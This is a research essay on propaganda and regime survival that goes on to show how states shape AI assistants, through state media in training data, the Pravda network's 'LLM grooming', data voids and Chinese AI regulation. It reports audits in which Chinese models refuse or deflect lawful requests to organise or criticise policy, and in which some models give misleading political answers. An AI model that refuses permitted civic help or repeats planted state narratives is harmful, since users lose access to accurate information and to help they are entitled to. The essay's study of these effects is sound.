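In *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, the economists Panagiotis Kyriazis and Edmund Lou (2025) set out conditions under which manipulation saves no regime. They find that if the first bit of exaggeration costs almost nothing, manipulation always saves some regimes that would otherwise have fallen. If even a slight exaggeration has a real cost, such as a bribe for each altered story, whether manipulation saves any regime depends on how costly it is for citizens to attack.

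Manipulating information saves regimes only when attacking them requires a moderate sacrifice from citizens. When the sacrifice is small, regimes manipulate information, but the same ones survive as would have without it. Citizens are so ready to act that a regime on the edge of collapse would have to exaggerate its strength enormously to deter them, which isn't worthwhile. Somewhat stronger regimes do exaggerate, and this reduces the size of protests, but they would have survived anyway. When the sacrifice is very large, regimes have no need to manipulate information and do not.

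This partly contradicts Edmond, who found that manipulation also saves regimes when attacking them requires little sacrifice, provided that information is precise enough for regimes to use manipulation at all. Both analyses find that when the effort of manipulation rises in proportion to the exaggeration and information becomes almost perfectly precise, every regime that could survive does. They also disagree about regimes that can start exaggerating with almost no effort. In Edmond's calculations, manipulation by these regimes backfires when information is scarce.

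Both analyses assume that citizens are highly rational. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2026) instead assumes that people take what they hear at face value, and finds that a regime close to collapse still does best to refrain from propaganda. Researchers have only recently begun to apply such models to data. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) does this for coups, where the people who must coordinate may be officers or members of the elite instead of ordinary citizens.

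### The appearance of competence

In Edmond's model, citizens would overthrow any regime they could. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman instead assume that citizens would keep a competent ruler, so the ruler needs to appear competent. In Guriev and Treisman (2015), *How Modern Dictators Survive*, citizens judge competence from their living standards, state propaganda, and what an informed elite tells them through independent media. They revolt if they decide that the ruler is incompetent.

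The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, co-optation (buying the elite's cooperation) or police, but all of this spending lowers the public's living standards. Censorship and co-optation are substitutes because both keep the elite's criticism from the public. Each makes propaganda more useful, since people are more likely to believe claims that nobody contradicts. Two otherwise similar countries may therefore settle into different patterns, one combining propaganda with co-optation and the other with censorship.

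An incompetent ruler can survive in this model as long as economic shocks are not too large. Their reputation may even improve while living standards fall. Citizens can attribute a modest fall in income to bad luck, particularly if the media blame world markets. A collapse in income is much harder to reconcile with good government, and it also leaves the ruler less money for propaganda and bribes. In countries that rely on censorship, the ruler responds to hard times by devoting a larger share of spending to censorship and propaganda.

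Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that rule by controlling information has been replacing rule by fear. Their data cover leaders who took power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Of those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% among leaders who started in the 1970s to 16% among those who started in the 2000s. In Peru, for example, Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations bribes of a million dollars or more to slant their coverage. When an aide suggested threatening to kill a television magnate, Montesinos preferred to strip him of his citizenship, which disqualified him from owning the station.

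The theory also implies that educated people should see through the ruler more often than others. In international polls, highly educated people in authoritarian states do tend to be more critical of the government and more aware of censorship than other citizens, while in democracies they are more likely than others to approve of the government.

These patterns fit the theory, but they do not show that rulers survived because they managed information well. Guriev and Treisman acknowledge that international pressure, the human rights movement and the declining appeal of authoritarian ideologies may also have reduced violence. They think the spread of education matters most. In *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020), ruling by managing information works better than open violence when the informed elite is large. If the elite grows too large for the ruler to bribe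 or censor, democracy replaces the autocracy.

### Propaganda that nobody believes

Some propaganda is too crude to make a ruler look competent. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in 2015 that it can still be useful, because a government that can force everyone to sit through an unconvincing message must be powerful. Abandoned Footnotes' *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) recounts a similar point that the historian Paul Veyne had made about Trajan's Column in Rome. The column's 184 carved scenes depict a war. Nobody standing below can make out more than the first two turns of the spiral, but the column's size was enough to impress people.

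Huang studied students who had to take political education courses at a Chinese university. Few took the courses seriously, and only 8% said they had studied for them even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the content were no more satisfied with the system of government than the others. But they were more likely to think the state was good at keeping control, and less willing to take part in dissent.

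Abandoned Footnotes, a politics blog, suggested another explanation: able students might both remember more and judge the government's strength more accurately. Huang's comparison controls for academic standing, which reduces this problem, but students who remember propaganda may still differ from those who forget it in ways that grades do not capture. The textbook study by Cantoni and colleagues compared students whose books had changed for reasons outside their control, and found that the books did persuade students. Its evidence that official teaching can change beliefs is stronger than Huang's evidence that it does not.

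An experiment gives the signalling argument firmer support. Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* reports an April 2016 study of 598 Chinese internet users, some of whom saw one of three official messages: a gushing poem about Xi Jinping, an editorial attacking a businessman who had criticised Xi, or a report that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely mocked television gala. Compared with those who saw no message, those who saw one had a worse opinion of the country and its government overall and were more interested in moving abroad. But their willingness to join a protest was about 7 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. The gala report barely changed opinions of the regime, yet people who read it were also less willing to protest, although the evidence for that single message is weaker.

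Participants may have hidden their willingness to protest because the messages reminded them that the state was watching. But fear of answering would probably also have made them praise the government more, and they criticised it instead. The experiment measured what people said immediately after one message, so it cannot show whether anyone later stayed away from a protest.

Huang concludes that crude propaganda increases short-term stability but reduces legitimacy, and that this loss becomes dangerous if the state's power later weakens. *Twisted tongue*, a 2025 study of China, argues that both crude and subtle propaganda have significant limits in a crisis, when dissatisfaction is growing and people expect the government to respond.

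### Approval, doubt and hopelessness

Controlling information can help defenders of an order in three ways. They may win real approval, as rulers do in Guriev and Treisman's model when citizens come to think them competent. They may leave people unsure whether anyone else shares their dislike of the order, which protects the government in Kuran's model. Or they may convince people that resistance is hopeless, as in Edmond's model and Huang's experiment. Only approval is legitimacy, and an order may need little of it. In Edmond's model, the regime can survive even though every citizen wants it gone.

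People may stay off the streets and give loyal answers to surveys because they approve of the regime, doubt that others share their opposition, or think resistance is hopeless. These three conditions tend to end differently. Approval usually fades as people change their minds. Doubt about others can disappear within days, once a large crowd shows people how many agree with them. Hopelessness ends when the regime looks beatable, for instance after it loses a war or when soldiers refuse to fire. A regime that has lost its citizens' approval may therefore last for years and then fall faster than one whose approval is gradually declining.

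The three also affect one another. Someone who finds a broadcast ridiculous may assume that it convinced the neighbours, and so stay quiet even if it convinced nobody. Over a longer period, doubt can turn into approval. Kuran argues in other work that when people hide their views, they distort public discussion, which in turn changes what people privately want. This is a second way for obedience to produce belief, as Ferrara claims it can, and it does not depend on people justifying their own conduct to themselves.

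### What an AI assistant would change

Suppose most citizens use the same assistant and the government can influence its answers. The effect on opposition depends on which model best describes the country, leaving aside for now that assistants may also learn from what their users write.

If Kuran's model is right, an AI assistant would affect opposition most through what it told people about each other. An answer that left out a small protest, or described it as the work of a few troublemakers, could keep at home someone who would protest only if others did. A refusal to help people organise might do the same. Conversations with an assistant are also private, so thousands of people might ask it on the same evening whether the election was fair without learning that others had asked. The company that runs the assistant could count these questions, and if it shared the count with the government,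 officials would know more about how widespread hidden discontent was than the people who felt it. These effects would be small in a country where few people privately wanted change.

In Edmond's model, an assistant that drew on hundreds of sources could give each user more precise information than a couple of newspapers. If the government could slant the answers, users would get more information but it would be less reliable, as happened with radio. Slanting one source that everyone shares may also be especially valuable to a regime, because in Edmond's calculations manipulation tends to bring a larger gain through a common signal than through separate individual ones. But if the assistant made it easier to check official claims against foreign sources, reliability would rise, and the regime could lose even though its citizens had more information.

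Kyriazis and Lou's result would depend on how much effort and risk a slight slant involved. A government that already controlled the developer could have a system prompt changed with almost no effort or risk, and in that case they find that manipulation always saves some regimes. If people regularly tested the assistant and even a small bias could cause a scandal, any slant would carry a substantial risk. Manipulation might then save no regime where protesting was easy.

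In Guriev and Treisman's model, an AI assistant could serve as both propaganda and censorship. It could attribute falling wages to world prices and leave out the economists who blamed the government. If this cost less than bribing editors and paying censors, the ruler could spend the savings on raising living standards, which would also make the government look more competent. A deep enough recession would still expose an incompetent ruler.

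Huang's argument suggests that an assistant that recited official slogans would remind users how powerful the state was, though they would probably think less of the state for it. A subtly slanted assistant would avoid this loss of respect, but users who did not notice the government's influence would not be reminded of its power, so the government would have to rely on the answers persuading them.

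## How does state-controlled media change AI systems that the state does not run?

A government can shape an AI assistant's answers without owning, regulating or even contacting the company that built it, because language models learn from text on the web and governments produce a lot of that text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026, *Nature*) argues that governments with tight control of their news media already influence ChatGPT and Claude in this way. The paper provides evidence about how state power affects what AI systems say, but it does not measure whether anyone believed the answers.

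Training a large commercial model twice, once with state-controlled news in the data and once without it, would show decisively how that news affects the model. But this would cost far too much, and developers don't reveal what they train on. Waight and colleagues ran six smaller studies instead. They accept that each result could have a more benign explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

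### State news in the training data

Five of the studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts for newspapers to print. Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed from these scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They call both sets state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or selects, regardless of who publishes it.

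The first study searched for state-coordinated writing in CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages that includes about 189 million Chinese-language documents. A document matched if it shared many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia's own site. A like-for-like comparison, which also counts copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites, gives a ratio of 12.

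Between 3% and 24% of the documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the name or institution. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. The official account is therefore most common on the subjects the government most wants to control. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

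Commercial developers might have filtered state-coordinated media out of their training data. To check, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of that media, gave commercial models the first ten words of each and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, though this doesn't show that they affected the opinions the models express.

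The models in the paper are old, so the team repeated several of the studies on models current in spring 2026. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports that the newer models complete far more of the phrases. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the team told the newer models, but not the older ones, to continue the text without comment, and allowed them longer replies. The newer models also recall more ordinary web text than the older ones.

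### What the text does to a model

For the third study, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and modify, and which had been trained on very little Chinese text. They further pretrained separate versions of it on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same post-training in English. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers about Chinese politics with the original model's and choose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the new version's answer about half the time.

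After only 6,400 scripted articles, it chose the new version almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The unscripted news covered similar events, so the larger effect of the scripted news must come largely from how the scripts describe events. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China "a democratic country".

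The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, whose writing overlaps with Chinese in the units of text that the model processes. It also spread to English.

The experiment trained Llama on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, and models retain recent material best. A commercial developer instead mixes such articles into a vastly larger body of text. The experiment shows that state scripts can change a model's answers, and Waight and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated it with Llama 3.1. The experiment does not show how much the scripts have changed ChatGPT's answers.

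Training a model for a country's language doesn't always bring its answers closer to that country's government's positions. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four open models that developers had adapted from the same original for different language communities. The researchers asked them about ten disputed wartime narratives, including Russia's claim to Crimea and its denial of the killings at Bucha. The model adapted for Russian speakers rejected Russian disinformation most firmly. The one adapted for Ukrainian speakers resisted it least when the questions were in Russian.

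### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state-coordinated media, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, as the altered Llama did. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

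A larger test that used language models as judges found the same pattern in GPT-4o and two Claude models. The gap was wider in the more capable models. Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88% of the time, compared with 69% for the smaller Claude Sonnet.

The fifth study used real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers differed by language in the same way. In a sample of the Chinese logs, half of the political requests were for help writing school essays or work documents, and those texts could become training data for later models.

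Neither study identifies the cause of the gap. Chinese people writing freely may well describe China more warmly than foreigners writing in English do, and English text about China may be unusually critical. The Llama experiment is the main reason to think that state scripts contribute.

Newer models show the same pattern. According to *Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 all answered more favourably in Chinese. The team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini refused nearly a quarter of the questions, so its result may not hold for the most sensitive subjects.

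DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, has only a small gap between the languages because its English answers are already strongly favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* compares models within one language, and Messing reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both languages. A test that only compared a model's answers across languages would miss this kind of slant. Training text may not fully explain the slant, since Chinese law and the developer can also influence the model directly.

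The language of a question affects chatbots' factual accuracy less consistently than it affects their tone. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 11 chatbots with ten false claims that favoured China. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English, according to *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), but three of them, including ChatGPT and Gemini, made more errors in English. When asked in Mandarin, Mistral's assistant said that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. When asked in English, it said it had found no credible evidence for the petition.

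### Beyond China

The sixth study covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the political text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in the local language and in English. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

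The less free a country's press, the more often answers in its own language were more favourable than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or more critical. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English. In newer models, and with China added, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers is −0.89, according to Messing, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

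This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same languages and did not find the pattern, which rules out the explanation that these languages produce more favorable answers about every government.

The preference falsification that Kuran described could explain part of the result. A model trained on public text would learn the approval people express publicly but not the hostility they hide, even if the government never scripted an article. Political power would still be affecting AI systems, but not only through control of newspapers.

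Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found political differences between languages on a larger scale. The study asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models to rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 to 100, where lower scores are more pro-Ukrainian, the average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. No language had a pro-Russian average, but scores leaned further towards Russia in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and which have given Ukraine less aid.

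Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but does not trace any. Ordinary differences in public opinion could produce the same pattern. The score closest to Russia's side was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, which has military ties with Russia. But Sango also has little text online, and a model may give less definite answers in a language it handles poorly.

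People cannot avoid these differences by switching assistants. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from five countries in 16 languages. The language of the question explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the models' political positions as the choice of model did.

### Which governments have most influence

Waight and colleagues propose that an institution will influence models most when it publishes a large amount of text on a subject, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording that models pick up easily, and writes in a language that has little other training text and few speakers elsewhere. A government that publishes in Spanish does not fit the last condition well, because people in some twenty other countries also write about politics in Spanish.

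Public health agencies may influence models in the same way that propaganda does. In a small additional study of official vaccine schedules in 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs of this influence, and signs that it again mattered whether a language was spoken mainly in one country.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) measured how much competition state media face in each language by searching two large public training datasets for the websites of state-owned or state-funded outlets. It found 118 million articles. State media supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 0.2% in Chinese, partly because there is so much other Chinese text. Outlets under government control published more than half of the Uyghur state media pages. The study counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, so it missed the copies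 elsewhere that made up most of the matches in CulturaX.

Independent media are withdrawing from the text that AI developers collect. Among English-language pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. With outlet classifications from 2022 instead of 2025, the share rose from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of this rise mainly to publishers blocking the programs that collect text for AI developers. Independent public broadcasters blocked these programs far more often than controlled outlets did. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English-language web pages in 2025, so an English-language model has plenty of other text to learn from.

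State media also reach users through AI search. *AI amplified narratives measuring propaganda in LLM citations* (2026), a report by the American think tank FDD, explains that major Western news sites charge readers and block AI companies' software, so assistants often send users to state media, which are free. When Li and colleagues supplied a model with a country's state media, the model's answers on territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. Articles written in English for foreigners had the largest effect.

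*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, points out that models also have less criticism to learn from when a government forbids it. Developers can filter out scripted articles, but filtering cannot supply the reports that journalists were never allowed to write.

### Claims without a visible source

People may find a government's claim more believable when they can't tell where it came from, since the distrust of official messages that Beetham and Huang described depends on recognising them. A model that has learned a government's account repeats it in the same helpful tone it uses for other answers, with no sign of who first wrote it. Brandon Stewart, another co-author of the paper, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

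This argument is plausible, but none of the six studies tested it on readers. The disguise is also imperfect, because anyone who has grown up with stock phrases from Chinese propaganda will recognise them. Lin and Blachez found such phrases, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", in 18% of the chatbots' Mandarin answers and 7% of their English ones.

The Chinese evidence also has limited bearing on how long Chinese citizens accept their own government, because ChatGPT and Claude are not officially available in mainland China and their Chinese-language answers mostly reach people elsewhere. Vietnam is a more direct case. Its press is among the least free in the world, most Vietnamese speakers live there, and its citizens can use ChatGPT. But the only evidence on Vietnam is the correlation across countries, with none of the detailed tests that Waight and colleagues ran for China.

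### Propaganda written for AI systems

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had meant to influence large language models (LLMs). The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that repeat Russian propaganda. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

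A month later, NewsGuard reported that the tactic was working. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

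*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result. In April 2025, researchers in Britain and Switzerland repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok the same 13 questions. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 8% of answers, and in most of these the chatbot warned that the claim was disputed or unverified.

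Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, for not publishing all of them, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. But NewsGuard had a separate category for such answers, which made up 48% of the total, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Outsiders can't tell how much the last criticism matters without the full coding rules. The academic audit is also limited because it covers only English and a single day.

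The study attributes the citations to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Nearly all the citations of Pravda came in answers to very specific questions, for instance about details of alleged biological laboratories that appeared only in Pravda stories. A chatbot that searches for such a detail finds only Pravda sites, because no others mention it. If the network had influenced the models broadly, its sites should also have appeared in answers to general questions.

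A propagandist can exploit a data void deliberately, or create one by inventing an event. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation monitor GDI, describes a test using questions chosen because only Kremlin-aligned sites answer them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those answers, and Claude in 28%. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral wrongly answered yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Because of how the questions were chosen, the 70% figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet such claims.

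The largest audit suggests that neither explanation accounts for the main source of Russian material. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda sites accounted for 1% of these citations. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where the assistants had other sources to choose from.

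The answers were generally factual but rarely labelled state-owned sources as such. The citations did not become more frequent as the election approached, and Russian-language answers about Sweden's election the same year had a similar problem, at 20.9%. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore blame how the assistants choose sources in Russian, not a campaign aimed at Latvian voters.

Propaganda that reaches an answer through search is, at least in principle, easier to remove than propaganda in the training data. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claims hardly changed, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. Some developers filter the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Pravda sites and other Russian state propaganda before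 pretraining. But links to the Pravda network can still enter training data through more reputable pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 such links on Wikipedia, in 44 languages.

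## What can governments and owners change in the AI systems they control?

A government that influences AI systems through training text, as Waight and colleagues describe, can't choose which answers will change. Governments and owners with direct power over an AI company can be more precise. A government can decide which assistants may operate in the country and which its agencies buy, and an owner can tell staff to change the product. These powers belong to the first link in the chain, from power to what AI systems say.

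Changes to an AI system take effect through the developer or the company that runs the service. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares the technical means these companies have. Filtering the pretraining text takes enormous computing power but has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat a fact that was never in its training text. Post-training takes less computing power, and its effects are lasting but shallower. System prompts, and filters that check questions and answers, are the easiest to change and have the shallowest effects.

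| Instrument | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and content law | A government, over services offered to its public | Slow to write, but then covers every new service | The rules, but not how each company applies them |
| Procurement | A government, over the systems it buys | Months or years, as agencies sign new contracts | The contract terms; suppliers disclose other details to the buyer |
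| Ownership | An owner or chief executive | As fast as staff can make the change | What the company announces or employees leak |
| Post-training | The developer | After a further round of training | The effect on answers |
| System prompt | The developer or operator | Minutes | The text, if the company publishes it |

### China's rules for AI services

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not harm the nation's image, undermine national unity or incite people to overthrow the socialist system. Any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator,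 before it opens to the public. The regulator can fine or shut down companies that don't comply.

The 2023 rules are still the basis for this system. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* puts the figure a year earlier at 611. Another 955 apps and functions running on already filed models had registered with local offices. Apps must display the name and number of the model they use, so people can tell which model is answering but not what its developer did to get it approved. China also introduced rules for human-like AI companions in July 2026, but these exclude question-answering services and work assistants, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

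A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how to test whether AI models follow the political rules. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which all have to meet the standard, helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to subvert state power. Developers may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They need a library of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content, and should update it every week. They also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

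Developers also need at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must not refuse. The second set covers China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. To pass, a model therefore has to discuss China's political system without harming the nation's image, which gives developers a reason to teach it the official account.

Companies may have to prepare far more than these minimums. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 questions that models should refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

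The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University, say it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But the regulator does intervene after AI systems are released. Pan and Xu note that during a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the regulator reported that companies such as 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

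### What Chinese models refuse

In 2023 and 2025, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, most of them a hundred times. The questions concerned events censored on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

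Sometimes the models gave misleading answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers left out or contradicted key facts, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. Some of the other Chinese models did no worse than the American ones on this measure, so the evidence on refusals is clearer.

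Pan and Xu found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that Chinese training text explains some of the refusals. But the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger than the difference between languages. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology or general caution can't fully explain it either. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it more open. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

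A comparison of refusal rates also can't show which political activities a model restricts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this with ten models: four American, four Chinese and two small ones that anyone could download. In each request, an ordinary citizen wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. Some wanted to organise other people around a government policy, for instance in a petition or a strike, while others wanted to research and write about the same policy alone. Half of the requests supported the policy and half opposed it.

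The researchers wrote three versions of every request, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same request when it was set in China and directed the user to official channels.

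The Chinese models' refusals also depended on what the citizen wanted to do:

| Request | Research and write alone | Organise other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% refused | 53.7% refused |
| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The models' refusal rate rose by 27 percentage points on average when a request involved organising others, and by 15 points when it involved opposing the government. For non-political community events, such as a charity book drive, organising others raised the rate by only 8 points. The models refused to help someone organise support for the government more often than they refused to help someone criticise it alone.

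In 2013, King, Pan and Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media. Censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. Even a rally in favour of the government shows people that they can gather and act together. Kuran's model shows how removing such posts could help a regime whose opponents hide their views. AI systems that refuse to help people gather could likewise make organising harder without changing what anyone believes.

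Liu and colleagues show that the models treat otherwise identical requests differently when they concern China. Their design doesn't show why, or at what stage of development the difference arose, and they don't claim that regulation caused it. The American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, which Chinese regulation is unlikely to explain. They refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, and they too were less likely to help people organise.

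A broader comparison was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues also gave the models harmful requests and compared the political ones with non-political ones of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of all possible splits of the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least that large, and the original difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

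The Chinese models also responded differently when the researchers repeated the main test in Chinese. Organising others mattered about as much as in English, but the gap between China and a foreign democracy shrank from 62 points to about 20. The models often deflected requests instead of refusing them, for instance by sending the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Deflections made up 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counted only outright refusals would have missed these deflections.

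### Restrictions that travel with a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. Some developers publish them, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without using the developer's service. The download includes restrictions that are part of the weights, such as gaps left by filtered pretraining text and refusals learned in post-training, but the company's system prompt, keyword filters and rules about user accounts stay with its service. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by telling users to change the subject and then erasing the conversation, which someone running a downloaded model would not encounter.

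China's technical standard gives developers a reason to build restrictions into a model's weights. Its 90% pass mark applies to the model's unfiltered output, so a filter that removes forbidden answers afterwards doesn't help the model pass. Models that run on phones are an intermediate case, because the standard requires them to come with a keyword library, which the company updates whenever the phone is online.

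Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of the restriction they observed was in the models' weights, and they counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals. The two small downloadable models together refused 36.8% of requests set in China and 22.2% of those set elsewhere, which suggests that some of the restriction is in the weights. But one of the two was American, so the result is weak evidence about how Chinese rules have affected published models.

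If the restrictions are in the weights, a foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese model may pass them on without knowing. Pan and Xu mention such concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. Passing them on would extend the Chinese government's influence to people who have never lived under it, but those people's views have little effect on how long Chinese citizens accept their government.

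### Purchasing rules in the United States

The American government has used its purchasing power to influence how language models answer. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Disclosing the system prompt is one way to comply. A supplier that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the violation can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system.

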